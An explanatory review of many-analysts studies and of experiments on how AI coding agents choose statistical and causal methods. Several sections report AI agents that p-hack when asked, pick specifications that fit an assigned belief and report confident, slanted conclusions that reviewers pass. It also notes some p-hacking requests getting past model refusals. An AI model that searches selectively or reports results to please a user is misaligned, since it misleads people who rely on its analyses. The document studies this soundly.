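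In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams use surveys from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then built its own models. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to AI agents and looked at a random sample of 20 of the human teams. Counting each team equally, 58.5% of the models had a confidence interval that included zero, 22.1% showed a significant negative effect and 19.4% a significant positive one.

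The organisers recorded the decisions behind every model, but those decisions left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. That variation was not necessarily random. A later simulation of the possible choices found that combinations of choices explain much more than any single choice, just as the positions of two switches together predict whether a hallway light is on, but neither position alone does. The teams' written conclusions were also only loosely related to their test results. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

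### Nonstandard errors

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers drew a new sample from the same population. In *Nonstandard errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues introduced the term "nonstandard error" for the variation that arises when researchers analyse the same sample differently. They had 164 finance teams test the same hypotheses on the same data. In a 2021 version of the paper, they reported that nonstandard errors were about as large as standard errors, and larger than the teams expected.

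If the two kinds of error are equal in size and independent, the total uncertainty is √2, or about 1.4, times the standard error. An estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero is then only about 1.8 times the total uncertainty, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

In *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics* (2021), Huntington-Klein, Arenas, Beam and colleagues chose two published causal results and had seven researchers replicate each one. The spread of the estimates was three to four times the average standard error. No two researchers reported the same sample size, and for one of the results the sign of the effect also varied. Many of the decisions behind these differences would probably go unmentioned in a published paper.

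These ratios are hard to compare, though, because estimates from a very large dataset have small standard errors, which make the same amount of disagreement look bigger. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* found only three many-analysts studies in the social sciences with comparable effect sizes and standard errors for every analyst.

### Fixing the design and cleaning the data

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) had 146 teams estimate the same causal effect three times, with less freedom each time, to find out which choices cause the spread (*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*). The teams estimated how much eligibility for DACA changed the probability of working full-time among Mexican-born people of Mexican ethnicity. DACA is a US programme that from 2012 gave work permits and protection from deportation to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children.

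In the first round, the teams chose their own research design and prepared the public survey data themselves. In the next round, the organisers specified who belonged in the treated and comparison groups and told the teams to compare how the two groups' employment had changed. In the last round, the organisers also supplied a cleaned dataset. The table gives effects in percentage points. The medians and ranges give more weight to more precise estimates.

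| | Free choice | Design specified | Design specified, data cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median effect | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Middle half of the estimates | 1.2 to 4.3 | 1.8 to 5.8 | 3.6 to 6.0 |
| Width of that range | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Teams with a significant effect | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Median sample size | 179,960 | 25,414 | 17,382 |

The medians are not strictly comparable, because the organisers narrowed the treated group after the free-choice round, partly to add an education requirement they had left out by mistake.

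When teams were given a design to follow, their estimates became slightly more spread out, mainly because many teams did not follow it correctly. Fewer than a third of the teams defined the treated group exactly as instructed. Some errors were small, such as including people who arrived at 16 when the rule required arrival before the 16th birthday. A few teams selected non-veterans instead of veterans, probably because they misread a code in the survey's documentation. Teams that followed the definition exactly tended to find larger effects, similar to those that most teams later found with the cleaned data. The others mostly reported effects like those from the free-choice round, so the estimates formed two clusters.

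Cleaning the data brought most teams' estimates closer together, but outliers remained, and the variance, which is very sensitive to them, did not fall significantly. Even with identical data, the estimates ran from −81 to +65 percentage points. No plausible effect of DACA is that large, so the extremes are almost certainly mistakes. Teams near the middle of the distribution still disagreed about significance, with 36% finding no significant effect.

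The 435 submissions used 333 different sets of control variables, but which variables a team included made little difference to its estimate. How a variable entered the model mattered more. Analyses that treated the effect of age as linear gave an average effect of 5.8 points, compared with 2.4 points for those that gave each age its own baseline. The teams chose these forms themselves, and a few outliers may account for part of the gap. Huntington-Klein and Portner don't expect this pattern to hold for other questions. In Cunningham's audit of the Brazilian data, for example, the choice of covariates was the largest source of variation.

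### A hundred published studies, analysed again

Each of these experiments covers one dataset or a handful of hypotheses, so an unusually awkward dataset could cause most of the disagreement. A much broader study, led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi and published in *Nature* in 2026, covered 100 published studies from the social and behavioural sciences. In it, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses, at least five per study. They received the original data and the central research question, and chose their own methods.

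IESE Insight's *Trust the data?*, published by a business school whose researcher took part, reports that 74% of the reanalyses supported the original claim. But estimates and their uncertainty often differed considerably, and the Max Planck Society's *Analytical method has impact on the findings* reports that all the analysts of a study reached the original result for only about a third of the studies. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, calls the analysts' conclusions "completely different" from those of the original researchers, which is wrong for most of the reanalyses.

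The one-third and 74% figures are compatible. If every reanalysis independently had a 74% chance of supporting the original claim, all five analysts of a study would support it only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). IESE Insight gives the observed share as 34%. If "the same result" means support for the original claim, unanimity was more common than chance alone would produce, and the disagreement was concentrated in some of the studies. About 131 reanalyses failed to support the original claim, which averages two dissenters out of five across the 66 studies without unanimity, so a typical contested claim still had majority support.

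The 34% also depends on the number of analysts. With ten per study instead of five, it would probably be lower, because there would be more chances for someone to disagree. If "the same result" means an effect of similar size, not just the same conclusion, the 34% measures numerical agreement and the calculation above does not apply. The 74% is more useful for deciding how far to trust a single analysis. It suggests that another competent analyst would fail to support a published claim about one time in four.

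Part of that shortfall may come from selective reporting of the original results rather than from the reanalysts' choices. Researchers are more likely to present results that just reach significance than results that just miss it, so a published analysis is more likely to show a strong effect than a defensible analysis chosen at random. Some reanalyses would therefore be weaker than the original even if every analyst chose at random among defensible methods.

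Experimental studies were more robust than observational ones. The Max Planck Society attributes this to the more complex structure of observational data, which gives analysts more options. Random assignment settles which groups to compare and removes the need to adjust for confounders, whereas an analyst with observational data has to choose the comparison group, the adjustment set and often the research design. The AI-run studies described earlier mostly use observational data, so the overall 74% may be too optimistic for them.

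Large samples did not reduce the disagreement. This is what one would expect if it comes from choices about the analysis.

### Vague questions

One objection to many-analysts studies, which Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl raised in 2021 about the red-card study, is that the teams disagree because they are answering different questions. Engzell (2023) makes a similar point about the immigration study in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. The data included two measures of immigration (four counting alternative sources) and six measures of support for social policy, covering jobs, healthcare, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. A team that relates the share of foreign-born residents to support for public pensions is estimating something different from a team that relates yearly net migration to support for housing, so both could be right even if their estimates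 have opposite signs.

Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. This reply shows why the spread matters, though it does not rebut Engzell's explanation of it. A person who asks an AI agent whether immigration reduces support for welfare is asking the same vague question, and will get one answer without learning that others were available.

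The DACA experiment was partly a response to the same objection. Many teams departed from the more precise instructions, so the experiment does not show how much vagueness contributes. But vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because in the final round every team had the same treated group, comparison group, outcome and data, and the middle half of the estimates still spanned 2.4 percentage points, compared with a median effect of 5.1.

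### Poor analyses and inexperienced analysts

Another objection is that some analyses are worse than others, so the spread among all of them exaggerates the spread among good ones. The DACA outliers and coding slips support this. So does the published version of the finance study, which found smaller nonstandard errors for research that was more reproducible or that reviewers rated more highly. But the 2021 version found only a weak connection, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

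Excluding poor analyses requires agreement about which ones are poor. In a related dispute about robustness in the social sciences, Auspurg argued that results become more reliable when researchers consider only "justified" models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, respond that experts disagree about which models are justified, and that the fixed-effects model Auspurg favours can increase bias. Peer review reduced disagreement among the finance teams but had no consistent effect on the DACA estimates. The DACA experiment was a weak test of what a journal's referees might achieve, because the reviewers were other participants and nobody had to revise.

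The DACA teams' estimates in the free-choice round barely predicted their estimates in the final round, with a correlation of 0.016. The correlation should have been higher if some teams were consistently worse or consistently inclined to find large effects. Most of the spread therefore seems to come from particular choices and mistakes rather than from stable differences between teams.

Volunteers may also be less skilled or careful than the specialists who normally publish on a topic. *The reliability of replications* describes how the immigration project recruited volunteers in teams of up to three. But the DACA experiment accepted only people with a record of work in applied microeconomics. Of those who finished, 87% had a PhD, and the organisers offered $2,000 for completing all three rounds. The two organisers separately tested whether participants' background predicted their estimates,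 using quite different methods, and neither found a strong relationship. The *Nature* study also found that analysts with more statistical expertise agreed with one another no more than the rest did.

Specialists might still recognise a problem in their own field's data that a good statistician would miss. The DACA figures cover too few specialists to show whether they do. All four researchers who worked on immigration but not labour economics defined the treated group correctly, while none of the eight who worked on both did. Participants were also paid and credited as authors regardless of the quality of their work, so they had less reason to check their code than researchers whose reputations were at stake.

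### Researchers' views and their results

Analysts' choices could also reflect what they want to find. Before the immigration study's teams began, the organisers asked participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The original paper concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, argue that the paper reached this conclusion because its regression mistakenly adjusted for features of each team's model. If views affect the estimates through the choice of model, that adjustment hides their effect.

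Without that adjustment, and after controlling for the teams' academic disciplines and experience, pro-immigration teams found more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes than anti-immigration teams. The difference was 0.085 with a standard error of 0.031, roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the estimates. Combinations of five choices accounted for 68% of the gap, or 54% with a different measure of the teams' views. The five choices were whether to merge the policy questions into one index, measure immigration as a stock or a flow, use a multilevel model, include every available country, and include the 2016 survey.

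Other participants, who had reviewed descriptions of the models without seeing their results, gave moderate teams the highest average rating. This could mean that strong views led to worse research. Borjas and Breznau also suggest that reviewers may have preferred conventional models, which tended to repeat the published finding of no effect. An unconventional model could still be closer to the truth.

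The evidence for a link between teams' views on immigration and their estimates is fragile. Only nine of the 71 teams in the analysis counted as anti-immigration, and before controls the average estimates were close, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration ones. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, trace the significant result partly to how the analysis coded disciplines. The regression gave each discipline category its own baseline, so it compared teams only with others in the same category. Four teams were alone in their categories, so they did not affect the estimated effect of ideology. Their 80 estimates went against the hypothesis, and when Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A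 Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that the coding was an error and see no need for a correction.

A result that depends on how four teams are classified is weak evidence that ideology shaped the estimates. Because so few teams opposed immigration, it is also weak evidence that ideology had no influence. Both sides had checked their conclusions against many alternative models. Borjas and Breznau found an effect at the 10% significance level in 88% of 883 models, which combined the specifications in their own tables. Auspurg and Brüderl varied the discipline coding, the weights and the controls, and found no significant effect in 81 of 84 models, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*.

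## How AI agents choose methods when the instructions leave them open

AI agents that run on the same language model sometimes make choices different enough to reverse the answer, even though they share all of their training. On other choices they agree, even where human teams, which bring different training, habits and views to the same data, are split.

### Where an unprompted choice comes from

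A language model writes a script one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. If the user hasn't specified a method, several things affect which method the script uses.

Convention probably has the most influence on an agent's choice of method. A model trained on thousands of scripts that fit a straight line to yearly data will tend to do the same, whether or not a line suits the question. The code library's defaults then determine any settings the script leaves out, such as the prior strength in the BDeu score. Developers of specialised systems also add instructions and tools that favour some methods. The wording of the question matters too. In the benchmark by Sawarni and colleagues, the word "assignment" apparently led GPT-5.3 to treat observational data as a randomised experiment.

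Finally, the same model can answer the same request differently because of the random draw. On many systems, a setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero the software picks the most probable token, and higher settings give less probable tokens more of a chance. The finished script looks the same whichever of these influences produced it, so experiments show agents' choices more clearly than the reasons for them.

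### Two systems built for causal analysis

*Causal-Copilot* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses among more than 20 methods for causal discovery and effect estimation. It first checks the table for missing values, linear relationships, Gaussian distributions and signs that the data mix different conditions. A language model compares the results with a stored profile of each method's theoretical guarantees, known limitations and past benchmark scores. The model discards unsuitable methods, ranks the rest and chooses the settings, unless the user has already done so. If the chosen method crashes, the model may change the settings or switch to another method.

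These checks can't reveal a hidden common cause, so the user, or the model using its background knowledge, has to choose between PC, which assumes there is none, and FCI, which allows for one. Some other choices follow a fixed rule. To match treated people with similar untreated ones, Causal-Copilot uses coarsened exact matching if the table has more discrete variables than continuous ones, and propensity score matching otherwise. Recoding age from years into age bands could therefore change the method. It could also change which people the estimate describes, because each method may leave different people unmatched.

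After searching for a graph, the system resamples the data many times and counts how often each arrow appears. It uses the counts to decide the clear cases and asks the language model about the uncertain ones. The model can delete an arrow, reverse it or restore one with weak statistical support. A high count shows that an arrow is stable across resamples, but the method's assumptions may still be false. In the advertising example with exact cancellation, PC would draw the false arrow from profit to sales in most of the resamples. The language model is not allowed to overrule high-confidence results, so it might be unable to use the fact that sales produce profit to correct the mistake.

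The user receives a PDF with a summary of the data, the graph and the reason for choosing the method. Even if the reason is good, the user can't tell from it what another method would have found.

*CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes a more general assistant that retains causal knowledge between tasks. Its instructions call it an "invisible causal reasoning backend" and tell it to build a causal graph without waiting for the user to ask. If it has data, it runs a diagnostic tool once, follows a recommendation that accounts for the computation required, and runs "ONE bounded discovery method first". It may run others afterwards, but the instructions don't require it to. Hulse and colleagues found that discovery methods often disagree on the same data, so if the assistant stops after one, the choice of method could easily determine the conclusion.

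The instructions are stricter about what CauProphet tells the user. It must state its assumptions and its confidence, and must not present a result as definitive if key assumptions are unverified. It must also record in its working notes whether each arrow came from the data, the definition of a measurement or a hypothesis. Wu and Lu don't ask it, in the instructions they published, to list the methods it didn't choose.

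Wu and Lu tested CauProphet on three simulated systems with known answers, three times each. It got the direction of the effect right in all nine runs. A simpler agent with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose a valid set of adjustment variables in all nine runs but got the direction right in only four. In the system with 11 variables, the simpler agent's average error was 171% of the true effect, compared with 7% for CauProphet. The tools and instructions around a model can therefore greatly affect its accuracy. However, the test was small, and it didn't measure how honestly the agents reported their assumptions.

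### 150 agents with the same market data

General coding agents come with less guidance about statistical methods, so their own habits are easier to see. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market, and asked each agent six questions about how the market had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 100 of the agents and Claude Opus 4.6 ran the other 50. The questions concern trends rather than causes, but answering them involves many of the same choices about measures, models and data as causal analysis does. Each agent worked in isolation because some agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's results.

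*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports how 150 agents answered the question "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and typically found growth of 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and typically found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both answers are right, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, and the price rose. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points across all 150 agents, but no more than 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure.

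Another question was whether the market had become more efficient, meaning that prices were closer to a random walk, in which past returns don't help predict future ones. An agent can measure this with the autocorrelation of returns, which is the correlation between earlier and later returns, or with a variance ratio, which compares the variance of returns over long and short periods. Among the Sonnet agents, 87% chose autocorrelation, while every Opus agent chose a variance ratio. Someone who picks one of these models is therefore also picking a measure, probably without knowing it.

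A small computational choice could also reverse the result. Agents that kept the sign of the autocorrelation typically found a change of −0.6% a year, while agents that took its absolute value found +1.6%. For example, if an autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, it has increased, but its absolute value has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05.

All 150 agents estimated the trend by fitting a line over time by least squares, 56% of them to the original values and 44% to logarithms. In the original finance study, 58% of the human teams instead averaged the relative change from one period to the next, which no agent tried. The wording of the task may explain part of this difference, because agents had to report an average change per year and a test against no change, which suggests a trend line.

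Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI Codex agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. When the question left little doubt about what to measure, the two companies' agents agreed closely. Both found that the quoted gap between buying and selling prices had shrunk by 6.2% a year. But 34 of the 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares. Someone who asked only Codex would probably have concluded that volume had clearly fallen, while most Claude agents reported that it had risen.

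### What happened when agents saw each other's work

In the next stage, two AI reviewers commented on each Claude agent's report, and the agent revised it. Although 42% of the agents changed their measure, the spread of the estimates hardly changed. Across the six questions, 28% of the revisions moved an estimate towards the median and 36% moved it away.

Each agent then saw the five reports that the reviewers rated highest, and this had a much larger effect. Of the 87 agents that had measured efficiency with autocorrelation, 62 switched to the variance ratio that the top reports used. Where agents converged on a type of measure, the spread within that type fell by 80–99%. The overall spread still grew for two questions, because the top reports introduced new options that only some agents adopted.

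Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation. The switch to variance ratios is weak evidence for this, since the top reports may have contained good reasons for using them. The changes in how agents measured volume are stronger evidence. After reading the top reports, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a convincing argument for one measure, most agents should have moved towards it. Agreement among agents that have read each other's work is therefore poor evidence that their answer is right.

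### AI and human choices on the original finance task

The 150 agents had different data from the human teams, so the two groups are hard to compare. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the original task to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 158 times and compared its choices with those of the 164 human teams. The table shows some of the choices for the question about market efficiency.

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 runs |
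|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend over time | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Leave out the opening or close of trading | 24% | 0% |
| Analyse daily values | 32% | 1% |
| Analyse yearly values | 45% | 75% |
| Use a variance ratio | 63% | 71% |

The figure for outliers may exaggerate the difference. The data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 wrote its code from a description without seeing any trades. A person who plots the data might notice extreme values and decide to deal with them, and an agent with access to the data could do the same.

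The AI agents' narrower range of choices usually led to less varied estimates. For efficiency, the middle half of the AI estimates spanned 4.2 percentage points a year, compared with 6.7 for the human teams. For clients' share of trading volume, which can be read almost directly from the data, the figures were 0.1 and 1.2. The main exception was the share of client trades that used market orders, where the AI estimates were more spread out than the human ones (4.1 against 0.8).

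The AI estimates also had a different median from the teams' on the more complex questions, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The median change in efficiency was −0.2% a year for GPT-5.2 and −1.1% for the teams. When the researchers replaced each analysis's result with that of the nearest path in a common set of options, the medians became +3.5% and −4.8%.

A departure from human practice isn't necessarily a mistake. If a quantity alternates between 100 and 200, it rises by 100%, then falls by 50%, and so on, so its average relative change is +25% even though there is no trend. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.2 didn't average relative changes and so avoided a bias that affected many of the human estimates.

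### Identical requests, different results

The experiments with Claude and GPT-5.2 allowed some randomness, so they don't show whether an agent would be consistent without it. Cui and Alexander (2026) tested this in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* with six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, and Gemini Flash 3 and Pro 3. The models had to combine records of government appointments in a Canadian province, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate rates for each department and run a regression. Cui and Alexander ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature ten times, for a total of 480 attempts.

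The results could differ between identical requests even at a temperature of zero. Most of the differences came from how the scripts prepared the data. For example, if two appointments have the same date, a script's sort order can determine which one counts as the original and which as the reappointment. Scripts also differed in how they handled missing department names, how they read years and which files they included. These choices produced distinct clusters of estimates rather than an even spread.

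Most attempts found no significant relationship, as did a human analyst, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. The study covers one descriptive task, and the models could not revise their code after seeing the results. Its findings are still relevant to causal work because an agent has to prepare its data before estimating any effect.

### Scatter and false agreement

Someone who relies on a single run may get an answer that the next run would contradict. Running the agent again reveals this kind of scatter, but it can't reveal a habit that every run shares. Suppose all runs share an error b, and each adds an independent random error with standard deviation s. The typical error of the average of n runs is then

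√(b² + s²/n)

If b and s are both 2 percentage points, the typical error is 2.8 points for one run and 2.1 for the average of ten. Averaging more runs can never bring the error below 2 points. But a standard error calculated from the ten answers would be only about 0.6 points, so the average would look much more accurate than it is.

Using models from different companies helps if they tend to choose different methods, as they did for trading volume, but they can also share a mistake. In an early test for the benchmark in *CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026), models from two companies both estimated 5.075 when the reference answer was 1.428. Both had used a standard package on a truncated range of the data. To someone without the reference answer, the second result would have looked like independent confirmation.

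### How well agents handle causal design

To test whether agents choose well, researchers use benchmarks with a reference answer for each question, because experiments on agreement can't show this. The table shows Sawarni and colleagues' GPT-5.3 results by research design, excluding the single randomised experiment. Regression discontinuity, in the second row, compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election.

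| Correct design | Questions | Right broad design | Every part right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Adjustment for measured confounders | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |

The 11% for regression discontinuity is too low, because that row contains all 28 answers that were marked wrong for using an acceptable alternative name for the estimand. In the last row, the model usually named the wrong design but the median error is small, so at least some wrongly specified analyses produced nearly the right number.

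The errors on instrumental variables are more serious, because finding an instrument takes knowledge that isn't in the table. For example, a study of whether having sisters affects men's views on gender roles used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument. GPT-5.3 missed this and chose to adjust for measured differences between families, the more conventional approach.

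*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) reports newer results for 12 models. Each task includes a story describing the causal relations between some variables, and most tasks also require the agent to analyse simulated data. Some effects cannot be identified from the available information, and the correct response is then to say so. All the models read the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but this is much easier than causal discovery because the story already contains the graph.

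The models differed far more in judging whether the data could answer the question. On an exam designed to resemble real datasets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks marked right or wrong, which include decisions about whether to answer. Google's Gemma 4 26B scored lowest, at 59%. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually on the basis of an instrumental variable.

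One of the stories shows why instruments are tempting. A subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. A hidden property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument, but on its own it can at best identify the effect on farms whose decision to irrigate depends on the subsidy, which may differ from the average effect over all farms. An economist could still estimate that average by assuming that irrigation has the same effect on every farm. If an agent reports the number without mentioning this assumption, the reader cannot tell that the answer depends on it.

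The models also varied in reliability over three runs of the same exam. GPT-6 Astra passed 94% of the right-or-wrong tasks in all three runs. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, passed 82% in at least one run but only 65% in all three. On a harder exam with noisier measurements, however, GLM 5.3 had the best overall score, followed by Claude Fable 5.1, because their numerical estimates were better. All 12 models tended to be overconfident about their numerical estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow.

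CausalVerify tests whether code that runs without errors also gives the right answer. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models 100 simulated problems and obtained 426 analyses that ran. Of these, 66 (15.5%) failed verification, 40 because the estimate was more than 50% away from the reference answer and 26 because the checker could not extract an estimate from the output. Tightening the allowed difference from 50% to 10% raises the failure rate to 27.2%.

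Failure rates varied widely between models. Among analyses that ran, 98% of those by a Claude Sonnet model passed, while 35 of the 45 by a Kimi model failed. Without the Kimi model, the overall failure rate would have been about 8%. Each model had only one attempt to write its code, so an agent that can inspect and correct its work might do better, provided it notices that something is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of design matters. Nine models each read descriptions of 23 published studies, committed to a design for each one and applied it to simulated data with the same structure. The models recovered both the estimate and its standard error in only 15.0% of cases. When the researchers supplied the reference design, along with details such as the type of standard error and which rows to include, the models succeeded in 51.5% of cases. The benchmark accepts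 only one answer to each problem, so some of the original failures were probably defensible choices that differed from the reference. The improvement may also be partly an artefact, because on the two newest studies, supplying the reference designs improved results only for models from the family that had helped to build them.

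## How prompts and repeated searching change an agent's conclusion

The agents in the experiments above had no reason to prefer one answer to another. Users may well have a preferred answer, and their prompts can reveal it, as when a manager mentions that a new product is a success and asks an agent to confirm this. Researchers imitate such users with a persona, a prompt that gives an agent a stated belief or aim before it analyses the data.

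A persona can change which specifications an agent tries, which result it reports, or how it turns the results into a verdict. Suppose an agent fits 20 models to test whether a policy raises prices. Four show a significant rise, two show a significant fall and 14 show no clear effect. If the prompt favours a rise, the agent could fit more models like the four, report only one of the four, or report all 20 estimates and conclude that the evidence points to higher prices. Someone who saw all 20 estimates could catch the selective report and the slanted verdict, but might not notice that the agent had favoured models likely to show a rise.

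### Stated beliefs and explicit requests

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three questions with four language models and five personas. The first was the red-card question from the 2018 study of 29 human teams. The others were whether AI tools slowed programmers down in a randomised trial and whether Americans who watch more television news have policy views that fit their political label more closely. Each question had a fixed estimand, so the agents could not disagree just because they measured different things.

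One persona was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false and one expected it to be true. The other two asked the agent to find support for the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these encouraged p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with this most extreme persona than with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 points on the programming question.

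Belief alone had much less effect. The sceptical and convinced personas differed only modestly, and their p-values looked similar to those from the neutral prompt. The gaps of 34 to 66 points therefore mostly measure how far agents comply when someone asks them to find support.

Another language model audited every run. It read the full transcript, including the code and its output, and passed 67% of the runs. The table shows the percentage it rejected.

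| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Convinced | Seeks support | Strongly seeks support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor rejected more than half of the runs that sought support, often because the agent had searched through specifications or overstated its findings. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas without eliminating them. More than 40% of the runs that sought support still passed, so a user who wanted an approved analysis would need only two or three attempts on average. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and under the first three personas it rejected far fewer runs by that model than by the others. The rejection rates can't show whether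 Sonnet did better work or the auditor was lenient towards analyses that resembled its own.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions for *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* and found a similar contrast. According to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, hints about the desired direction shifted the estimates only modestly in both studies, but explicit prompting could inflate them. Some requests got past the models' refusals.

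### Opposite beliefs over ten rounds of analysis

Belief had a much larger effect in the main experiment of *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, where every agent had to search at length. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and studied whether immigration affects support for welfare programmes, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each of these four questions, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received an opposing one. The prompts told them to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for any particular result.

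Each agent fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results between rounds. It then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results. For immigration, the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents' estimates were on average 2.0 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents'. The gap was 2.8 points among 42 of the human teams that had studied the same question, and the researchers conclude that the agents reproduced 72% of the human ideological gap.

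That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers classified the human teams by whether they expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, which is not the same as opposing immigration. It is also unclear how much of the human gap comes from the teams' views, given the dispute between Borjas and Breznau and their critics.

The agents differed from the human teams more sharply in statistical significance. The average z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents and by 0.6 between the two groups of humans. A reader would have seen the two groups of agents report confident, opposite findings. The agents' estimates were no further apart than the humans', so the agents had probably reported models with smaller standard errors.

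The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, so that any remaining link with welfare attitudes was due to chance. The two groups of agents still reached opposite conclusions, with a gap of 0.8 points. A long search makes it easy to find support for either conclusion by chance. If there is no effect, and each model independently has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant positive one, the chance of finding at least one such result is 22% after ten models and 92% after 100. Real models share most of their data, so the true chances are lower, but they still rise as the search gets longer.

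### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical average results on all four questions. The gap widened over later rounds, and the models that agents finally chose fitted their assigned beliefs better than the average model from the tenth round. The researchers attribute the widening between the first and tenth rounds to exploration and the further increase at the end to selection, and find that both contributed substantially. However, the two effects are hard to separate fully because agents chose each new set of models after seeing the earlier results.

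The choice of immigration measure shows how exploration affected the estimates. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the yearly flow tended to give positive ones. Compared with the anti-immigration agents, the pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using a flow measure and 0.62 times the odds of using a stock measure. Both measures are reasonable, so neither group had to do anything improper to move its average.

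The agents' written reasoning shows the same asymmetry. Two agents with opposing beliefs ran simple regressions and got similar, slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent blamed unmeasured differences between countries and decided to give each country its own baseline.

Many economists would have made the second agent's adjustment whatever they believed about immigration. Across all the agents' specifications, country baselines made a negative estimate more likely, so adding them would not reliably have helped the pro-immigration side. A reader could identify the bias only by comparing the two responses, because one agent looked for a flaw in an unwelcome result and the other accepted the same result.

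### What reviewers noticed

Most of the reports looked sound to reviewers. An AI reviewer running on a different company's model passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and its pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. Human reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report. A majority of the reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

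These pass rates don't show that most of the agents' original scripts were free of serious errors, because another AI agent had checked each script before the review and, where necessary, repaired its method for calculating standard errors. The reviewers read a short structured summary of the final specification and did not see the other 99 models, so they could not have known that an agent had picked the model that best suited its belief.

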